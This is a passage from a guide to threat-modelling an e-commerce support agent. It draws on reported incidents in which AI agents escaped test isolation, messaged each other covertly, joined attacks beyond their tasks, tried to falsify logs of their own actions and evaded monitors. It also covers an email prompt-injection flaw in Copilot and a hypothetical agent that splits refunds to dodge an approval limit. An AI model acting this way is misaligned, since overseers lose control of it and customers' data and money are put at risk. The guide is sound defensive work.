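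Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. It has also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment.

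Anthropic also wants prompts to use "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", so that the model has a valid instruction rather than a false statement if the connection turns out to be open.

Isolation wouldn't have prevented every incident. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. That incident is closer to the shop's situation, because the support agent also needs real access to do its job.

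The incidents suggest four assumptions that a team should write down and test.

| Assumption | What happened | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach the internet | OpenAI's agents went through a shared service, and Irregular's environment had an open connection | Try to reach an outside address directly and through every shared service |
| Agents can't communicate with each other | About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents did | Leave a file as one agent and look for it as another |
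| Every task has a permitted solution | No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Have someone demonstrate a solution first |
| Staff would notice a violation and stop it | OpenAI let a test continue after an alert | Stage a harmless violation and time the response |

The first test would have exposed Irregular's mistake in minutes, but it might not have exposed OpenAI's problem, because the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. A boundary that depends on complicated software therefore needs a second, independent control.

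### Should the register list the agent as an adversary?

In threat models, "adversary" usually means a person, but Bishop Fox has reported that some organisations assume their own AI agents are insider threats.

The Hugging Face breach supports that assumption. The agents began with legitimate access, shared what they learned and divided up the work. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they had written in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. A team is more likely to ask who can alter those logs if it treats the agent as an insider rather than a tool.

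The alternative is to analyse the agent as a faulty component. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, meaning the test setup was mainly at fault. The models had received false information and kept working on their assigned task. On this view, the team should look for the conditions that make the agent fail, much as Mauri and Damiani do for datasets. In OpenAI's data, for example, agents were more likely to use the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had more time to work on them. A team can change both conditions without knowing whether an agent has anything like a motive.

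In September, Anthropic partly changed its view after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model kept taking offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now says the incidents involved biased reasoning and recklessness. It still found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

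The choice matters because clearer instructions are a sensible fix for a faulty component but offer little protection against an insider. OpenAI found that the instructions and software in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. Attacks are still possible, however, and the results for Mythos 5 suggest that their rate could vary a lot between models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

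Monitoring has a similar weakness. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen caught it. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

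A team doesn't have to settle the agents' motive, which even the investigators describe differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. By NIST's definition, a threat source doesn't have to be hostile, so the register can list the agent as one and record what it could do with its access.

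Suppose a customer of the shop is owed 250 euros. The agent can't pay more than 100 euros without approval, so it makes three payments that are each within the limit. No attacker is involved. The two approaches would add different entries to the same row.

| Field | Agent as an insider | Agent as a faulty component |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The agent splits a refund to avoid approval | The agent can't complete a refund properly and finds another way to do it |
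| Preconditions | Access to the refund tool | A claim above the limit, and instructions to resolve every complaint |
| Response | The payment code adds up all refunds on an order before applying the limit | The agent can pass the case to staff, and its instructions tell it when to do so |
| Acceptance criterion | The code sends all 50 attempted split refunds to staff | The agent passes on at least 190 of 200 claims above the limit |

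The shop should use both responses, but only the first is a reason to trust the limit. The second makes the agent more useful because customers with large claims reach a person sooner.

### An email attack on a deployed product

The incidents described so far all happened in tests that asked models to hack something, with some safeguards removed. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an ordinary office product that answers questions using a person's emails and files. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could disclose confidential data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack was possible, but not that attackers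 were using it.

EchoLeak has the same cause as SHOP-04, but the data leaves by a different route. The shop's agent replies directly to the outsider, whereas Copilot answered the employee, and data could escape because the software displaying the answer contacted an outside address.

SHOP-04 doesn't cover that route, because its second control checks only where replies go. Support staff also read the agent's text when they approve refunds above 100 euros. If their screen automatically loads images from addresses in that text, a hidden instruction could send data out without a reply to the outsider. The database credential limits what the agent could disclose, but the shop should also display refund requests as plain text, which is an easy change.

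### Which events should reopen a row?

Each incident points to at least one event after which a team should look at its threat model again.

| Event | Reason | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | A new internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face breach | Which rows rely on how the old model behaved? |
| A new tool or permission | OpenAI's agents used their access to the package service to exchange messages | What else does this access allow? |
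| A new data source | EchoLeak began with an email that Copilot could retrieve | Who can write to it? |
| A failed assumption | OpenAI resumed its tests after fixing one set of flaws, and agents found others | Which other rows rely on the same assumption? |
| An incident elsewhere | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests | Do we assume the same thing? |

A failed assumption is the most urgent of these, even if it has done no harm yet. The shop should let any engineer on duty switch off a tool when an assumption fails. Only Ruiz should be able to switch it back on, unless the failure could expose the whole order database, in which case the decision should be Keller's. Otherwise an engineer who has just fixed one flaw may restart the tool without checking whether the boundary itself is sound.

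Anthropic's experience is good evidence for reviewing incidents elsewhere. It identified three incidents the day after it began searching, although the earliest of them dated from April. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Representative Casar points out that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

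A small company can't investigate every security story, but one person could read the main reports each month and compare them with the company's written assumptions. If a report contradicts none of the assumptions and suggests no new route to an asset, the team can move on. EchoLeak would have needed investigation because it revealed a new route.

The team also needs a fixed review date. OpenAI warns that security gaps can result from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and it might be that none of these changes would prompt a review on its own. SHOP-04's fallback date of 1 April 2027 is almost six months away, which is a long time if the provider updates its model often. A review every three months would be safer.

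### A higher refund limit and a new model

Suppose the shop plans to raise the agent's refund limit from 100 to 250 euros and, separately, to replace its language model. Each change would require reviewing different rows of the threat register.

| Row | Limit rises to 250 euros | Model replaced |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtains another customer's order (SHOP-04) | Stays closed | Reopens for the tests of resistance and usefulness |
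| The agent pays a refund that staff have refused | Reopens, because each error can cost more | Stays closed if the payment code checks for refusals |
| An attacker obtains many refunds in one night | Reopens, because fewer refunds will use up the daily cap and honest customers may have to wait | Stays closed if the payment code enforces the cap |
| The agent splits a large refund | Reopens, because the tests must use the new limit | Reopens for the test of passing cases to staff |
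| An email plants a false refund entitlement in the notes | Reopens, because a false entry is worth more | Stays closed if the agent can save only fixed fields |
| The agent calls a damaged lamp safe | Stays closed | Stays closed with fixed replies; reopens if the model has to recognise these emails |
| The provider keeps prompts for too long | Stays closed | Reopens if the provider or its terms change |

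The team should add a new model version to the review triggers in SHOP-04, since the row now includes tests of the model's behaviour.

Ruiz shouldn't approve the higher limit only because the old one caused no trouble. Ordinary code can enforce a 250-euro limit as reliably as a 100-euro one, but the shop would lose more from each improper payment. She and Keller need to decide whether that loss is worth the time staff would save on approvals.

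The rows that stay closed after a model change rely on code outside the model. The Hugging Face breach showed that such code can also have flaws, and that a more capable model may find them. The shop's agent is much safer because it can only fill in values for a few fixed tools. If the shop let the agent run code it wrote, the team would have to reopen every row in the table.
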